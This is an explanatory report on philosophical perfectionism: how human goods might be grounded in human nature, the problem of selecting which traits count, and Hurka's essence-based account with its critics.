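# Grounding human goods in human nature, and the problem of selecting the right traits

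## What does it mean to ground human goods in human nature?

In philosophy, perfectionism is the view that the human good consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature. On this view, knowledge is good for people because they are by nature reasoners, and friendship is good for them because they are by nature social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) lists Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green among the writers who held some version of perfectionism.

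Most philosophers who discuss the view today treat it as a theory of well-being, or "prudential value", which means how well a life goes for the person living it. Something is "prudentially good" if it is good for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who get the money, but that doesn't settle whether giving it was good for the donor. Theories of well-being also deal only with what is good for someone in itself. That excludes dental work, which is good for people because it spares them pain later, but it might include freedom from pain.

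There are three standard kinds of theory about what is good for people. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for people in itself. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

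### The question a list leaves open

John Rawls made famous the case of someone who wants to spend life counting blades of grass. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about the other lives open to her, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist seems forced to conclude that this is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, so long as she is informed and isn't suffering from a neurosis. Others take the case as a reason to adopt an objective list theory, on which knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for her and counting grass isn't, whatever she wants.

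She can fairly ask why, and "because it isn't on the list" is a poor answer. Prinzing's *Explanatory perfectionism* gives the standard complaint that a list looks arbitrary if someone asserts without explanation that pleasure, knowledge and achievement are good, and offers no principled ground for leaving out, say, virtue and meaning. This combines two complaints, that nothing explains why the listed things are good and that nobody has a test for new candidates.

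Published lists of objective goods differ. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Fletcher's list, one of the best known, omits knowledge, the stock example of an objective good. Fletcher suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, she benefits from reaching an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge separately would count the same good twice. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, mentions health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience, and doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list. Reichlin also points out that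 the lists overlap considerably.

Fletcher proposes to settle such disputes by imagining two people with identical bundles of goods, adding the candidate good to one of them, and asking whether she now seems better off. Most readers will see no improvement if she gains a daily hour of grass-counting, but many will if she gains an understanding of physics. This counts against grass-counting but doesn't explain to the mathematician why it isn't a good. Fletcher replies that "all explanation stops somewhere", and that the hedonist can't say why pleasure is good either. Rice adds that demanding a feature common to all the goods begs the question against people who think there are several basic goods and no such feature.

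These replies show that list theorists aren't the only ones with unexplained starting points, but not that explanation has to stop at the list. The hedonist can use a single unexplained claim to decide whether any new candidate is a good, whereas the list theorist has to go back to intuition each time.

Reichlin tries to do better without perfectionism. He proposes that the goods on the list share the property of being desirable, which for him requires five things:

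- most people want the good most of the time;
- most people who have it welcome it, including those who hadn't wanted it;
- the satisfaction it gives lasts;
- people who have overlooked its benefit can come to see it;
- people miss it badly when they lose it.

Grass-counting is ruled out from the start because hardly anyone wants to do it. But Reichlin holds that a thing's desirability in this sense rests on "basic features of human nature". Although he distinguishes his view from some forms of perfectionism, here he relies on human nature as they do.

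### The three parts of a perfectionist theory

Fletcher separates theories that enumerate the things that are good for people from theories that explain why those things are good. The Ten Commandments are an enumeration of wrong acts, he notes, while the divine command theory is an explanation of what makes acts wrong. Perfectionism belongs with the explanations. A perfectionist can accept the list theorist's list item by item and then add that each item belongs there because it develops something in human nature. (Prinzing takes this further and lets hedonists and desire theorists use the same explanation for their own goods.)

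To do this a perfectionist has to supply three things. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, sets them out, following Dorsey (2010), in *Three Arguments for Perfectionism*:

1. The Perfection Principle: if a human being develops and exercises a capacity central to human nature, that is good for them.
2. A rule that identifies the central capacities, together with the list of capacities that meet it.
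3. An account of what developing and exercising a capacity involves, either one account for all of them or a separate one for each.

Together they yield a list of developed and exercised capacities, which proponents hope will resemble the list of goods people already believed in.

Von Kriegstein's concern is with ambitious perfectionists, who allow only the Perfection Principle to be a claim about value. They must work out the rule for central capacities, and the account of their exercise, without asking what it would be good for people to do. George Sher, himself a perfectionist, saw that the explanation is circular if an activity is valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity and the capacity is fundamental because exercising it is valuable. Even a single word can break the restriction on evaluative claims. Gwen Bradford, another perfectionist, used to write of the "excellent exercise"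 of human capacities but later wrote mostly of exercising them. Von Kriegstein suspects she saw the problem, which is that "excellent" is an evaluative word and encourages readers to fill in the theory with their opinions about which exercises are good.

Even the ambitious version relies on a claim about what is good, the Perfection Principle, so it doesn't derive values from facts alone. On this version, just one such principle, plus a description of human beings, is enough to ground human goods.

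The usual example of how these parts fit together is Thomas Hurka's derivation of the value of knowledge in his 1993 book on perfectionism, which von Kriegstein reconstructs in a slightly simplified form. Hurka starts from the Perfection Principle. He counts capacities as central if they belong to the essence of a human being, and he thinks theoretical rationality, the capacity to form beliefs for reasons, does. On his account, exercising that capacity to a high degree means holding many beliefs that are true, justified and related to one another in complex ways. Someone who does that knows a great deal, so Hurka concludes that knowledge is good for human beings.

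The mathematician who counts blades of grass is using her reason in a sense, and she acquires thousands of true, justified beliefs about how many blades each square yard contains. If exercising theoretical rationality only meant accumulating such beliefs, she would be doing very well. She falls short because of the requirement of complexity. Her beliefs about the lawn are connected only by addition, while a proof or a theory of grass growth ties many beliefs into a structure. Perfectionism can therefore explain why she is wasting her gifts, but almost all of the explanation comes from its account of exercise, and little from the essence of human beings.

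It therefore matters where the requirement of complexity comes from. Ideally it would follow from what reasoning is, but it might have been added because trivia already seemed worthless. Hurka openly acknowledges that value judgments have a role at this stage. According to von Kriegstein, Hurka treats knowledge as the most valuable of several plausible readings of what it means to exercise theoretical rationality to a high degree. Von Kriegstein calls this a modest version of the project, in which human nature fixes the outline of the good and value judgments fill in the detail.

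### Aristotle's function argument

The idea of grounding human goods in human nature goes back to a short passage in Book I, chapter 7, of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle has just observed that everyone agrees the chief good is happiness, but that this is a platitude until someone explains what happiness is. To explain it, he suggests finding the function (in Greek, *ergon*) of a human being. His argument runs roughly as follows.

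1. Where a thing has a function, its good lies in that function. The good of a flute-player, as a flute-player, lies in the playing.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be odd if the human being had none.
3. This function must be peculiar to human beings. That excludes nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. An active life of the part of the soul that has reason is what remains.
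4. A good thing of a given kind performs the function of that kind well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well.
5. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue and, if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete.

Aristotle adds that this activity must fill a complete life, because a short period of it does not make a person happy. *The Concept of Ergon* (Baker 2015) translates his conclusion as activity "of the rational part of the soul on the basis of virtue", which is more explicit about which part of the soul is active.

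Aristotle's argument already contains the three parts of a modern theory. The link between a thing's good and its function corresponds to the Perfection Principle. The requirement that the function be "peculiar to human beings" is the rule for central capacities, which Aristotle applies by excluding whatever plants and animals can also do. The requirement that it be performed "well", or "in accordance with virtue", is the account of how those capacities should be exercised. This last part would violate the modern restriction, because virtue is clearly an evaluative notion. Aristotle wasn't trying to obey that restriction, and neither are his closest modern followers, including Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, who hold that the concept of human nature is inherently normative.

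The argument has gaps. Aristotle supports the claim that human beings have a function with rhetorical questions about carpenters and feet. A carpenter has a function because people want things made of wood, but it is less clear what a human being as such would be for. The encyclopedia entry on well-being raises a different worry, that Aristotle confuses what is good for a person with what makes someone a good person. Playing well makes someone a good lyre-player, but she may hate the lyre. Similarly, a reader could grant that a good specimen of humanity will be virtuous and still insist that pleasure, power or honour would be better for him. The entry's reply on Aristotle's behalf is that his case doesn't depend on this argument alone, because much of the rest of the *Ethics* consists of portraits of virtuous and vicious lives, which separately support the claim that the virtuous life is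 the better one to have.

### Two uses of the word

Philosophers also use "perfectionism" for views that don't appeal to human nature. Rawls used the word for the demand to maximize "human excellence in art, science and culture", and Derek Parfit for a concern with "the best things in life". Others have used it for theories that specify a set of objective goods. The encyclopedia entry on perfectionism calls these views "objective goods perfectionism" and the Aristotelian kind "human nature perfectionism". Hurka (2021), in another encyclopedia article, *Perfectionism*, also distinguishes a broad sense, in which perfectionists just list the goods, from a narrower one, in which they ground the goods in human nature.

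Someone who is a perfectionist only in the broad sense has a list of goods, and so still has to answer the mathematician. A perfectionist in the narrow sense can offer her an answer, but must say which properties are central to human nature and show that developing them explains why the goods are good. According to the encyclopedia entry, critics doubt whether any account of human nature can have plausible results and still explain anything.

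### Well-being and the good life

Hurka would object to the phrase "good for" in the account so far. His theory describes the good human life, and he thinks the fundamental idea in ethics is that of a thing's being simply good. He had already called the phrase quadruply ambiguous and the curse of moral philosophy in *'Good' and 'Good for'* (Hurka 1987).

Hurka (2020) makes the fuller case in *Against 'Good for'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*. He begins with ordinary uses of "good for", such as saying that oil changes are good for a car, vegetables are good for your health, or a tax cut is good for the rich. The phrase need not express a special kind of value in any of these. He then compares two arguments. In the first, people ought to promote what is simply good, only what is good for individuals is simply good, and only pleasure is good for individuals, so people ought to promote only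 pleasure. The second leaves out what is good for individuals and goes straight from "only pleasure is simply good" to the same conclusion. Hurka asks what the extra step in the first argument adds.

Defenders of well-being reply that the notion captures the point of the whole subject, that some things are good for the person who has them. G. E. Moore raised a similar challenge in 1903, and the entry on well-being answers that he assumed what he set out to prove, that "good" is the only evaluative notion anyone needs. Some cases also seem to require both "good" and "good for". A doctor who wears herself out in an epidemic and dies young may have led an admirable, even excellent, life that still went badly for her. The entry on perfectionism allows for such lives, and so prefers to define perfectionism in terms of an excellent life, which is a broader idea than well-being.

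Most recent writers haven't followed Hurka here. Von Kriegstein thinks Hurka is plainly asking the same questions as theorists of well-being, so perfectionism and its rivals are either all theories of well-being or all theories of what is simply good. He uses the vocabulary of well-being because it is the usual one. This report does the same, treating the Perfection Principle as a claim about what is good for people, and it uses "perfectionism" on its own to mean the view that appeals to human nature. Hurka's arguments about which capacities are central still apply, since he also needs a rule for choosing them. The choice of words matters more with a capacity like cunning. A successful swindler may exercise it superbly, and it is easier to believe that this is good for him than that it makes his life a good human life.

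## Why is it hard to say which human traits ground goods?

If cunning is a central human capacity, the Perfection Principle implies that a swindler's frauds are good for him. Most perfectionists would reply that cunning isn't central, but they need a rule for deciding which traits are. People reason, make friends and write music, but they also sneeze, gossip, hold grudges and go to war, and only some of these traits look like the basis of a good life.

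The selection problem is the problem of finding this rule. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It excludes trivial traits, such as sneezing.
2. It excludes bad traits, such as cruelty.
3. It keeps the traits behind the things that are good for people, such as knowledge and friendship.
4. It does this without using the word "good" or a disguised equivalent.

The fourth condition, the ambitious perfectionist's restriction on evaluative claims, causes most of the difficulty. Without it, "pick the traits whose exercise is good for people" would be a perfect rule. A rule that picks every human trait uses no evaluative words and leaves out no goods, but it also picks traits like sneezing, whose exercise is not a good. Philosophers can still use their opinions about what is good to test a proposed rule, but they can't write those opinions into it.

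A trait is trivial, in the sense that matters here, if exercising it does nothing in itself for a person who is indifferent to it. Dale Dorsey uses the example of farming, which may well be good for someone who loves it. But it is hard to believe that a person who doesn't care about crops and livestock is missing part of the human good. If farming were a central capacity, perfectionism would imply that she is, because the theory doesn't make goods depend on what people care about.

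### Williams's examples

The best-known examples come from the philosopher Bernard Williams's criticism of Aristotle's function argument in *Morality* (1972). Williams argued that someone who looked without preconceptions for traits that separate people from other animals could find several besides reason, such as making fire, having sex without regard to season, despoiling the environment and killing things for fun. If reason is the core of the good life because it is distinctively human, these activities have an equal claim to that role.

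According to course notes from Pomona College, Williams raised three other objections. First, the life of reason can conflict with ethical life, as when Gauguin left his family to paint. Second, people can use some distinctively human traits well or badly, and Williams thought it "terrible" to imagine how someone might take the advice "be a man!" literally. Third, being helplessly in love is as distinctively human as rationally approving of someone's character, so it is unclear why reason should take priority over passion.

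Williams concluded that the traits that distinguish people from other animals can't settle by themselves how people should live. He was writing about morality, so some of his points need adjusting for a theory of well-being. A trait that is irrelevant to morality, such as a sense of humour, could still be very good for its owner. His example of making fire carries over easily, because an afternoon of striking flints doesn't benefit someone with no interest in it. Killing for fun is a harder case, because a perfectionist could accept that it makes the killer's life go better while still condemning it, though few want to. Hurka uses the term "wrong-properties objection" for the general charge that a concept of human nature gives value to traits that have none.

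### Are the bad traits part of human nature?

A perfectionist might answer Williams by denying that people are cruel or murderous by nature and blaming bad societies instead. If that were true, condition 2 would be met automatically, because an accurate description of human nature would contain no bad traits to exclude.

Anthropology gives little support to the hope that universality will identify the traits that ground human goods. In *Human Universals* (1991), Donald Brown collected features of behaviour, language, society and mind with no known exceptions in any society. A perfectionist would welcome much of his list, including music, reciprocity and mourning for the dead. But the list also includes gossip, body decoration, envy, ethnocentrism and a greater tendency among men than among women to kill, as well as rules against violence. Since both violence and the effort to restrain it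 are universal, we can't use universality to decide which of the two to develop.

Brown's list doesn't show how far back the violence goes. To find out, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and for more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present. For each they calculated the percentage of recorded deaths caused by members of the same species. These killings include infanticide, cannibalism and attacks between groups in other mammals, and war, homicide, infanticide and execution in humans.

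They found reports of such killing in almost 40% of the species, and it accounted for about 0.3% of deaths across all the mammals. Closely related species tended to have similar rates, so the researchers could estimate the human rate from humanity's position on the mammals' family tree, much as one might guess a person's height from her relatives' heights. They estimated a rate of 2.0% of deaths for humans, more than six times the mammal average, and 1.8% for the common ancestor of the apes.

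Gómez and colleagues predicted the 2.0% from the family tree, so they compared it with the figures they had recorded in human populations. The prehistoric figures didn't differ from it. Figures for most historical periods were higher, and they fell sharply in the modern and contemporary ages. The team concluded that people have inherited a propensity for violence and that culture can modify it.

In *Lethal violence deep in the human lineage*, a commentary published alongside the study, Pagel (2016) imagined a follower of Rousseau objecting that the 2% might reflect only early humans' circumstances, not anything innate. Pagel answered that animals adapt genetically to circumstances that last long enough. But he granted that rates of lethal violence in later human samples, some as high as 15 to 30%, rose and fell too quickly for genes to explain.

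In his case for the power of society, Pagel overstates how far homicide has fallen below the predicted 2%. He puts homicide in modern societies at under 10 in 100,000, and calls that about two hundred times lower than 2%. But the 2% is a share of all deaths, while a homicide rate is the share of living people who die by homicide in one year. If one person in a hundred dies each year, 10 homicides per 100,000 people make up 1% of deaths, half the predicted figure. Many countries have much lower homicide rates than that, so the decline is real.

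The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes criticized the study itself in *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence* (2016). He objected that aggression isn't one trait that can be traced through a family tree, that the archaeological data left out many sites, and that the team hadn't shown violence to be an adaptation. But he thought the 2% figure fitted the available evidence, and he disagreed mainly with how it was interpreted. He argued that if killing stayed near 2% for most of human evolution and rose when societies became more complex and unequal, the data are evidence that society caused the increase.

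A later study supports part of this criticism. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, gathered data on five types of aggression in 100 group-living primate species, including humans. Killing adults of one's own group, killing adults of other groups and killing infants tended to evolve together, but the link was only moderate, and it was weaker among females. Milder aggression had little connection with any kind of killing. Majolo and colleagues criticise the 2016 study for pooling different kinds of killing, and conclude that nobody can call a species "indiscriminately" violent or peaceful. About a fifth of the species they studied killed adults and 65% killed infants, though the data show only whether killing occurs in a species, not how often.

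None of the critics denies that human beings have the capacity to kill one another, and the wrong-properties objection requires only that capacity. A perfectionist who hoped to find only benign traits in human nature therefore needs a reason to exclude this one. A propensity that depends on circumstances is still part of what people are like, and many good traits depend on circumstances just as much; few children, for example, learn to read without teaching.

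The primate study also suggests that excluding "violence" as a single item may not be enough. Majolo and colleagues point out that killing adults is easier when the attackers cooperate and plan ahead, for instance by deciding where to ambush and how many attackers they need. Perfectionists hope to keep the capacities for planning and cooperation, since achievement and friendship depend on them. Williams's remark about ambiguous traits therefore applies to the best items on the list as well as to the doubtful ones.

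### Four simple rules

A trait might count as central if it is unique to human beings, universal among them, statistically typical of them, or favoured by natural selection. The table applies each of these four rules to the same seven traits. "In" means that the rule counts the trait as central. The entries treat traits as capacities. For example, most people have the capacity to kill, even though few ever use it.

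| Trait | Should it count? | Unique | Universal | Typical | Favoured by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | Yes | In | In | In | Doubtful |
| Friendship | Yes | Out | In | In | In |
| Pleasure | Yes | Out | In | In | In |
| Making fire | No | In | In | In | Doubtful |
| Sex without regard to season | No | In | In | In | In |
| Cruelty | No | In | In | In | Doubtful |
| Killing other people | No | Out | In | In | Disputed |

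Aristotle's rule is **uniqueness**, which selects the traits that only humans have. Gilabert notes in *Perfectionism and Dignity* (2021) that this rule wrongly excludes pleasure, which other animals also feel, and may wrongly include the deliberate infliction of psychological torment, which perhaps only humans practise. It would also exclude friendship if chimpanzees or dolphins have friends. It does exclude killing members of one's own species, but only because many other mammals do it too.

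That last result shows that the rule wrongly makes the human good depend on what other species can do. Gilabert repeats an example from Robert Nozick, in which people discover beings on a distant planet who reason as well as humans do. Reasoning would no longer be unique to humans, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped being good for them. The rule also implies, just as strangely, that if every other animal that feels pleasure died out, pleasure would become unique to humans and start to be good for them. Fletcher adds that there may be no capacity that only humans have, in which case, on this rule, humans would have no nature and so no good.

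**Universality** doesn't depend on comparisons with other species, but it is ambiguous. If a trait must belong to every human being, the rule excludes reasoning, because newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't reason. It still includes trivial traits, such as the ability to block the sun from someone else's view. Gilabert uses this example against the stricter rule that a central capacity must be essential to human beings, but it applies here too, because whatever is essential to humans is also universal among them. If a trait only has to appear in every society, as Brown's universals do, the rule includes reasoning, but also envy and ethnocentrism.

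Under the **typicality** rule, a trait qualifies if most people have it. Reasoning qualifies even though some people lack it, and so do friendship and pleasure. But every common, worthless trait also qualifies, so the rule fails the first two conditions as badly as universality does. It also makes what is good depend on how many people have a trait. If a disease left most people unable to form close attachments, friendship would no longer be typical, and the rule would imply that it was no longer good for the people who still had friends.

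The count also depends on the period it covers. Pagel dates the origin of the species to between 160,000 and 200,000 years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* traces the skills needed for life in large, settled, hierarchical groups to the period after agriculture began, around 12,000 years ago. A trait typical of people today may therefore have been rare for more than nine-tenths of human history, and the rule doesn't specify which period to use.

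Natural selection offers a more principled test, since it picks out traits by what they did for human ancestors. But selection favours whatever helped those ancestors reproduce, and that may include violence. Gómez and colleagues describe violence as a possible adaptive strategy because it can bring the perpetrator mates, status or resources, although they add that it isn't adaptive in every situation. Fuentes replies that evolution has shaped almost everything about people but that very few things are adaptive strategies, so anyone who calls lethal violence one has to show its specific benefits. Under the selection test, the outcome of this dispute would decide whether killing is part of the human good. This seems to be the wrong kind of evidence, because proof that killing helped Pleistocene humans reproduce wouldn't show that it is good for people.

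The same rule might exclude abstract reasoning, which Aristotle and Hurka both put near the centre of the human good. Proving theorems is unlikely to have helped our ancestors have more children, and the ability would be excluded if it came as a by-product of more practical kinds of problem-solving.

### Narrowing and widening

A perfectionist who accepts all this can still try to improve the rule. In 2024 Dorsey explained why this is difficult. When a theory counts too many traits as central, perfectionists can only fix it by narrowing their account of human nature. Hurka's refined rule does this by requiring that a trait be essential to human beings and essential to them as living things. But an account narrow enough to exclude making fire and having sex in any season also tends to exclude some real goods.

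Dorsey's example of a lost good comes from P. G. Wodehouse's novel *Right Ho, Jeeves*. Bertie Wooster escapes his Aunt Dahlia's angry telegrams by going to his club, where he spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. Dorsey holds that the afternoon, or at least the pleasure of it, was good for Bertie. Yet Bertie barely exercised his reason, and throwing cards is a minor achievement at best. Someone might attribute the benefit to his friends' company, so Dorsey imagines Bertie alone, displaying no excellence of any kind, and thinks he would still have benefited a little.

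On Fletcher's test of two matched lives, most people would judge Bertie slightly better off with that afternoon than without it. A strict perfectionist could say that rest is useful because it prepares him for better things, but this isn't very convincing in Bertie's case, and the afternoon seems worth having even if he does nothing useful afterwards. Gilabert mentions another option, which is to count pleasure separately, so that perfectionism explains only some of what is good for people. That answers the objection but leaves the theory with two unexplained starting points.

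The remaining option is to widen the account of human nature until it covers Bertie's afternoon. Gwen Bradford counts the pursuit of pleasure as a fundamental human capacity because humans characteristically seek pleasure and avoid pain. Dorsey objects that the same reasoning would readmit Williams's examples. Humans also characteristically have sex in every season, so a man who feels sexual desire only in winter would be failing to exercise a human capacity, and his life would be worse for that reason. He may be missing something, but the seasonal limit on his desire is a poor explanation of what it is.

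Dorsey doesn't claim to have proved that the right account is impossible. Suppose a rule ranks traits by how central they are to human nature, and the perfectionist then decides how far down the ranking to go. If the ranking measures uniqueness, fire-making ranks above pleasure, so every cut-off either includes fire-making or excludes pleasure. The perfectionist would need a different ranking, and Dorsey's argument doesn't show that none would work.

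A perfectionist could get a better ranking by ordering the traits by hand, with reasoning and friendship at the top and cruelty at the bottom. But Gilabert points out that a selection that excludes all the wrong properties has probably relied on evaluative views about which traits are worth having, so the theory avoids over-inclusion only by becoming circular. The ranking therefore needs another basis, and most perfectionists have looked for it in the distinction between traits that humans merely happen to have and traits they couldn't lack and still be human.

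## Can the essence of a human being select the right goods?

Thomas Hurka built his 1993 book *Perfectionism* on that distinction. An essential property is one that a thing could not lack and still be what it is. Many philosophers distrusted talk of essences until Saul Kripke revived it in the 1970s with examples such as gold. Kripke argued that something could be gold without being yellow, but not without having the atomic number 79. Hurka had come across perfectionism in Aristotle, Leibniz and Hegel as a student in Toronto. In *On Normative Ethics*, Hurka (2014) recalls thinking that Kripke's account of essential properties could rehabilitate perfectionism.

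### Narrowing down human nature

Hurka reaches his definition of human nature by elimination. One candidate he rejects is Aristotle's view that human nature consists of the properties only humans have. As Williams and Nozick showed, this view counts making fire and killing for fun as part of human nature, and it makes the human good depend on whether beings on other planets share our properties.

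Replacing distinctive properties with essential ones excludes Williams's examples, since people who had never learned to make fire, or who mated only in spring, would still be human. But humans share some essential properties with other things. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, and human beings necessarily occupy space. Nobody can develop their self-identity, so a perfectionist might ignore it. People can occupy more space than they do, however, so the Perfection Principle would count gaining weight as a form of self-realization.

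Requiring that a property be both essential and distinctive excludes these two, since stones also take up room. But it again makes human nature depend on what other species are like. If Nozick's distant reasoners existed, rationality would not be part of human nature, even if no human being could lack it. The combined definition also excludes most of bodily life, because other animals have hearts and lungs, so it cannot explain why health is good for people.

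Hurka settles on the properties that are essential to humans and "conditioned on their being living things", so the comparison is now with inanimate matter. A corpse still occupies space, but it no longer breathes or thinks.

This condition works best if it admits the properties that humans have only because they are alive. People reason only because they are alive, even if a machine could reason too, but they would take up space whether or not they were alive. If the condition instead admitted only properties that no lifeless thing could have, a machine that reasoned would remove rationality from human nature, and the problem of the distant planet would return in another form.

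### Finding out what is essential

Hurka has two ways of finding out which properties are essential. One is to imagine cases and judge them. Kripke, for example, judges that a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, but that an animal that looks exactly like a tiger and has the insides of a reptile isn't. To test whether rationality is essential to humans, we can imagine creatures with human bodies whose mental life, generation after generation, never rises above that of sheep. For Hurka's theory to work, we must judge that they aren't human.

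His other method relies on scientific explanation. Gold's atomic number explains its density and much of its chemistry, so we have reason to count the number as essential and the colour as incidental. Hurka similarly looks for the properties central to the best explanations of human behaviour. We explain why a woman is standing at a bus stop by citing her belief that a bus is coming and her intention to get to work. We explain an enormous range of human behaviour this way, and every such explanation assumes that people form beliefs and act on intentions. Dogs may do so too, but people also have beliefs about the distant past and plans that take decades.

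Neither method is entirely safe. People who already admire reason may be quicker to deny that the sheep-minded creatures are human. Explanations are less open to that bias, but they may not single out anything attractive. If the best explanation of human behaviour centred on competition for status, the theory would imply that status-seeking is a large part of the human good.

### Bodies, beliefs and plans

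According to the chapter abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, Hurka concludes that humans essentially have bodies and are essentially rational. Human bodies have circulatory, digestive and other physiological systems, which produce good health when they function well and athletic excellence when they function at a higher level. Human rationality is both theoretical and practical, and practical rationality is the capacity to form intentions and act on them. Hurka thinks that developing the body has less value than developing either kind of rationality, and that the two kinds are roughly equal in value.

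He measures the development of rationality by counting beliefs and intentions and weighting each by its quality. He most wants to count justified true beliefs, from which he derives the value of knowledge. The matching intentions are achievements, which are intentions that people carry out after having good reason to expect success.

The mathematician on Harvard's lawns has plenty of such beliefs, so everything depends on quality. Hurka argues that if beliefs get their value from rationality, the measure of quality has to be formal. It can take account of how beliefs and intentions are structured but not of whether their subject matter is worthwhile. He proposes two formal measures:

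- **Extent** is how much of the world a belief or intention takes in. The belief that it is raining in Leeds covers one city for an afternoon, while a theory of how rain forms covers every shower there has ever been.
- **Hierarchical organization** is how many other beliefs or intentions come under it. The theory of rain explains many particular facts about weather, and a plan to build a railway governs thousands of smaller plans to survey land and hire crews.

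Hurka uses the same measures to explain the value of political action, co-operation and mutual love. A politician's plans can cover a whole country, and two people who love each other have interconnected knowledge and plans. His moral theory requires everyone to promote the greatest development of the nature of all humans, as Haji (2010) puts it in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*.

Both measures count against the mathematician's beliefs, because each of her tallies covers one square yard of turf and even the grand total explains none of them.

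Her intentions rate higher, however. She has a single goal that takes years and governs thousands of smaller ones, so by extent and hierarchy her project is more like building a railway than like eating lunch. Hurka could reply that her smaller goals are all alike, since he prefers lives that contain different instances of the same perfection. But if she planned the count in stages, with sampling methods, a trained staff and several rounds of cross-checking, the formal measures would rate it quite highly.

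Hurka might accept this. In a 2006 paper on games, he argued that difficulty is a source of value even when the goal is trivial, as it is in golf. That view is defensible, but it poorly explains why counting grass is a waste of her life. He can say at most that she could have achieved something more complex.

### What gets through the rule

The table applies Hurka's rule to some of the traits that caused trouble for the simpler rules and to a few new traits. The entries reflect judgments about possible cases, and readers may disagree with some of them.

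| Trait | Could a human being lack it? | Do humans have it only because they are alive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making fire | Yes | Yes | Out |
| Cruelty | Yes | Yes | Out |
| Friendship | Yes | Yes | Out, but partly recovered through rationality |
| Pleasure | Yes | Yes | Out |
| Occupying space | No | No | Out |
| Circulation of the blood | No | Yes | In |
| Liability to disease | No | Yes | In |
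| Abstract reasoning | No, according to Hurka | Yes | In |

The rule correctly excludes every example on Williams's list without using the word "good". It excludes both cruelty and making fire because a person incapable of either would still be human.

Liability to disease is harder to exclude. Any human body can fall ill and only living things can, yet nobody thinks that falling ill easily is part of the human good. Hurka could answer that illness is the breakdown of a capacity, which is surely right. But "breakdown" implies a standard of how a body is supposed to work, and a list of essential properties doesn't supply one. Blood pressure raises a similar problem, since a living human being must have some but too much is unhealthy. So "functioning to a high degree" can't mean having a great deal of each essential property. For the body, it has to mean something like functioning as a healthy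 body does.

Practical rationality also brings back some of what the rule excluded. Killers plan and co-operate too, and a well-organized massacre has both extent and hierarchy. Because these measures are formal, Hurka can't rate an intention lower for being wicked. He rejects the traditional view that perfecting yourself requires acting morally towards others, so he can allow that the organizer achieves something and still condemn the massacre for what it does to the victims.

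In the 2014 essay, Hurka raises a related difficulty for philosophers who try to derive the virtues from human flourishing. If they understand rationality in a morally neutral way, people can exercise it in malicious acts as much as in kind ones. If they build into it a grasp of true principles, such as that one should promote other people's happiness, they have assumed what they meant to prove.

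### People who cannot reason

Newborn babies can't reason. Taken literally, the claim that rationality is essential to human beings implies that newborns aren't human beings.

Olson and Witt's *Against Person Essentialism* attacks the closely related claim that no person could exist without being a person, meaning a being with mental capacities such as self-awareness and intelligence. They argue that if this were true, nothing could gain or lose those capacities. A foetus could never become a thinking adult, and the adult could not survive into severe dementia. They add that the view can't easily account for the mental powers that foetuses and people with dementia do have. Hurka's claim has the same structure, but concerns human beings rather than persons.

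A defender of Hurka could interpret the claim more loosely. Perhaps a human being only needs the capacity to acquire reason, which nearly all newborns have, but a child with very severe brain damage may not have even that. Perhaps a human being only needs to reason at some time in life. This includes people with dementia but not a baby who dies at a week old. Bodily capacities raise the same problem, since some people who have lost their intestines live for years on intravenous feeding and are obviously human.

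One could instead say that rationality belongs to human beings in general, though an individual can be human without it. Most people would probably accept this. But if a human being can lack rationality, the idea of essence no longer explains why rationality was selected over other widespread traits.

Hurka's theory can't fully explain what is good for people who will never reason. A child who will never form a belief for a reason still has a heart and lungs, so the theory can explain why health is good for her, but not why it is good for her to be held or to hear music that she likes. It also can't easily explain why her condition is a misfortune, because if reason isn't part of her nature, she isn't missing anything that is good for her under the Perfection Principle.

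### Kitcher's objection

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher made the best-known criticism of Hurka's project in *Essence and perfection* (1999), using it as a test case for objective theories of value. Kitcher held that such theories have to explain why the things they call good are good. Hurka's theory has the right form for this because it traces the goods back to human nature, but Kitcher argued that it fails on its own terms. He doubted that biology supplies the kind of essence Hurka needs, and von Kriegstein notes that he is among the critics who press the wrong-properties objection.

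A reply to Kitcher's article reduced his argument to two steps: objective theories must take a certain explanatory form, and theories of that form fail. The reply conceded that Kitcher's own version is more qualified, but noted that the failure of Hurka's theory wouldn't by itself refute objectivism. List theorists such as Fletcher and Rice would reject the first step, since they deny that a list of goods needs this kind of explanation. Hurka can't give that answer, because he set out in 1993 to provide such an explanation.

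Some philosophers sympathetic to Aristotle have replied instead that Kitcher attacked too strong a form of essentialism. They think a useful account of human nature doesn't need to identify any property that every human being must have. They may well be right, but Hurka can't simply use their reply, because his rule defines human nature by exactly such properties.

### Do species have essences?

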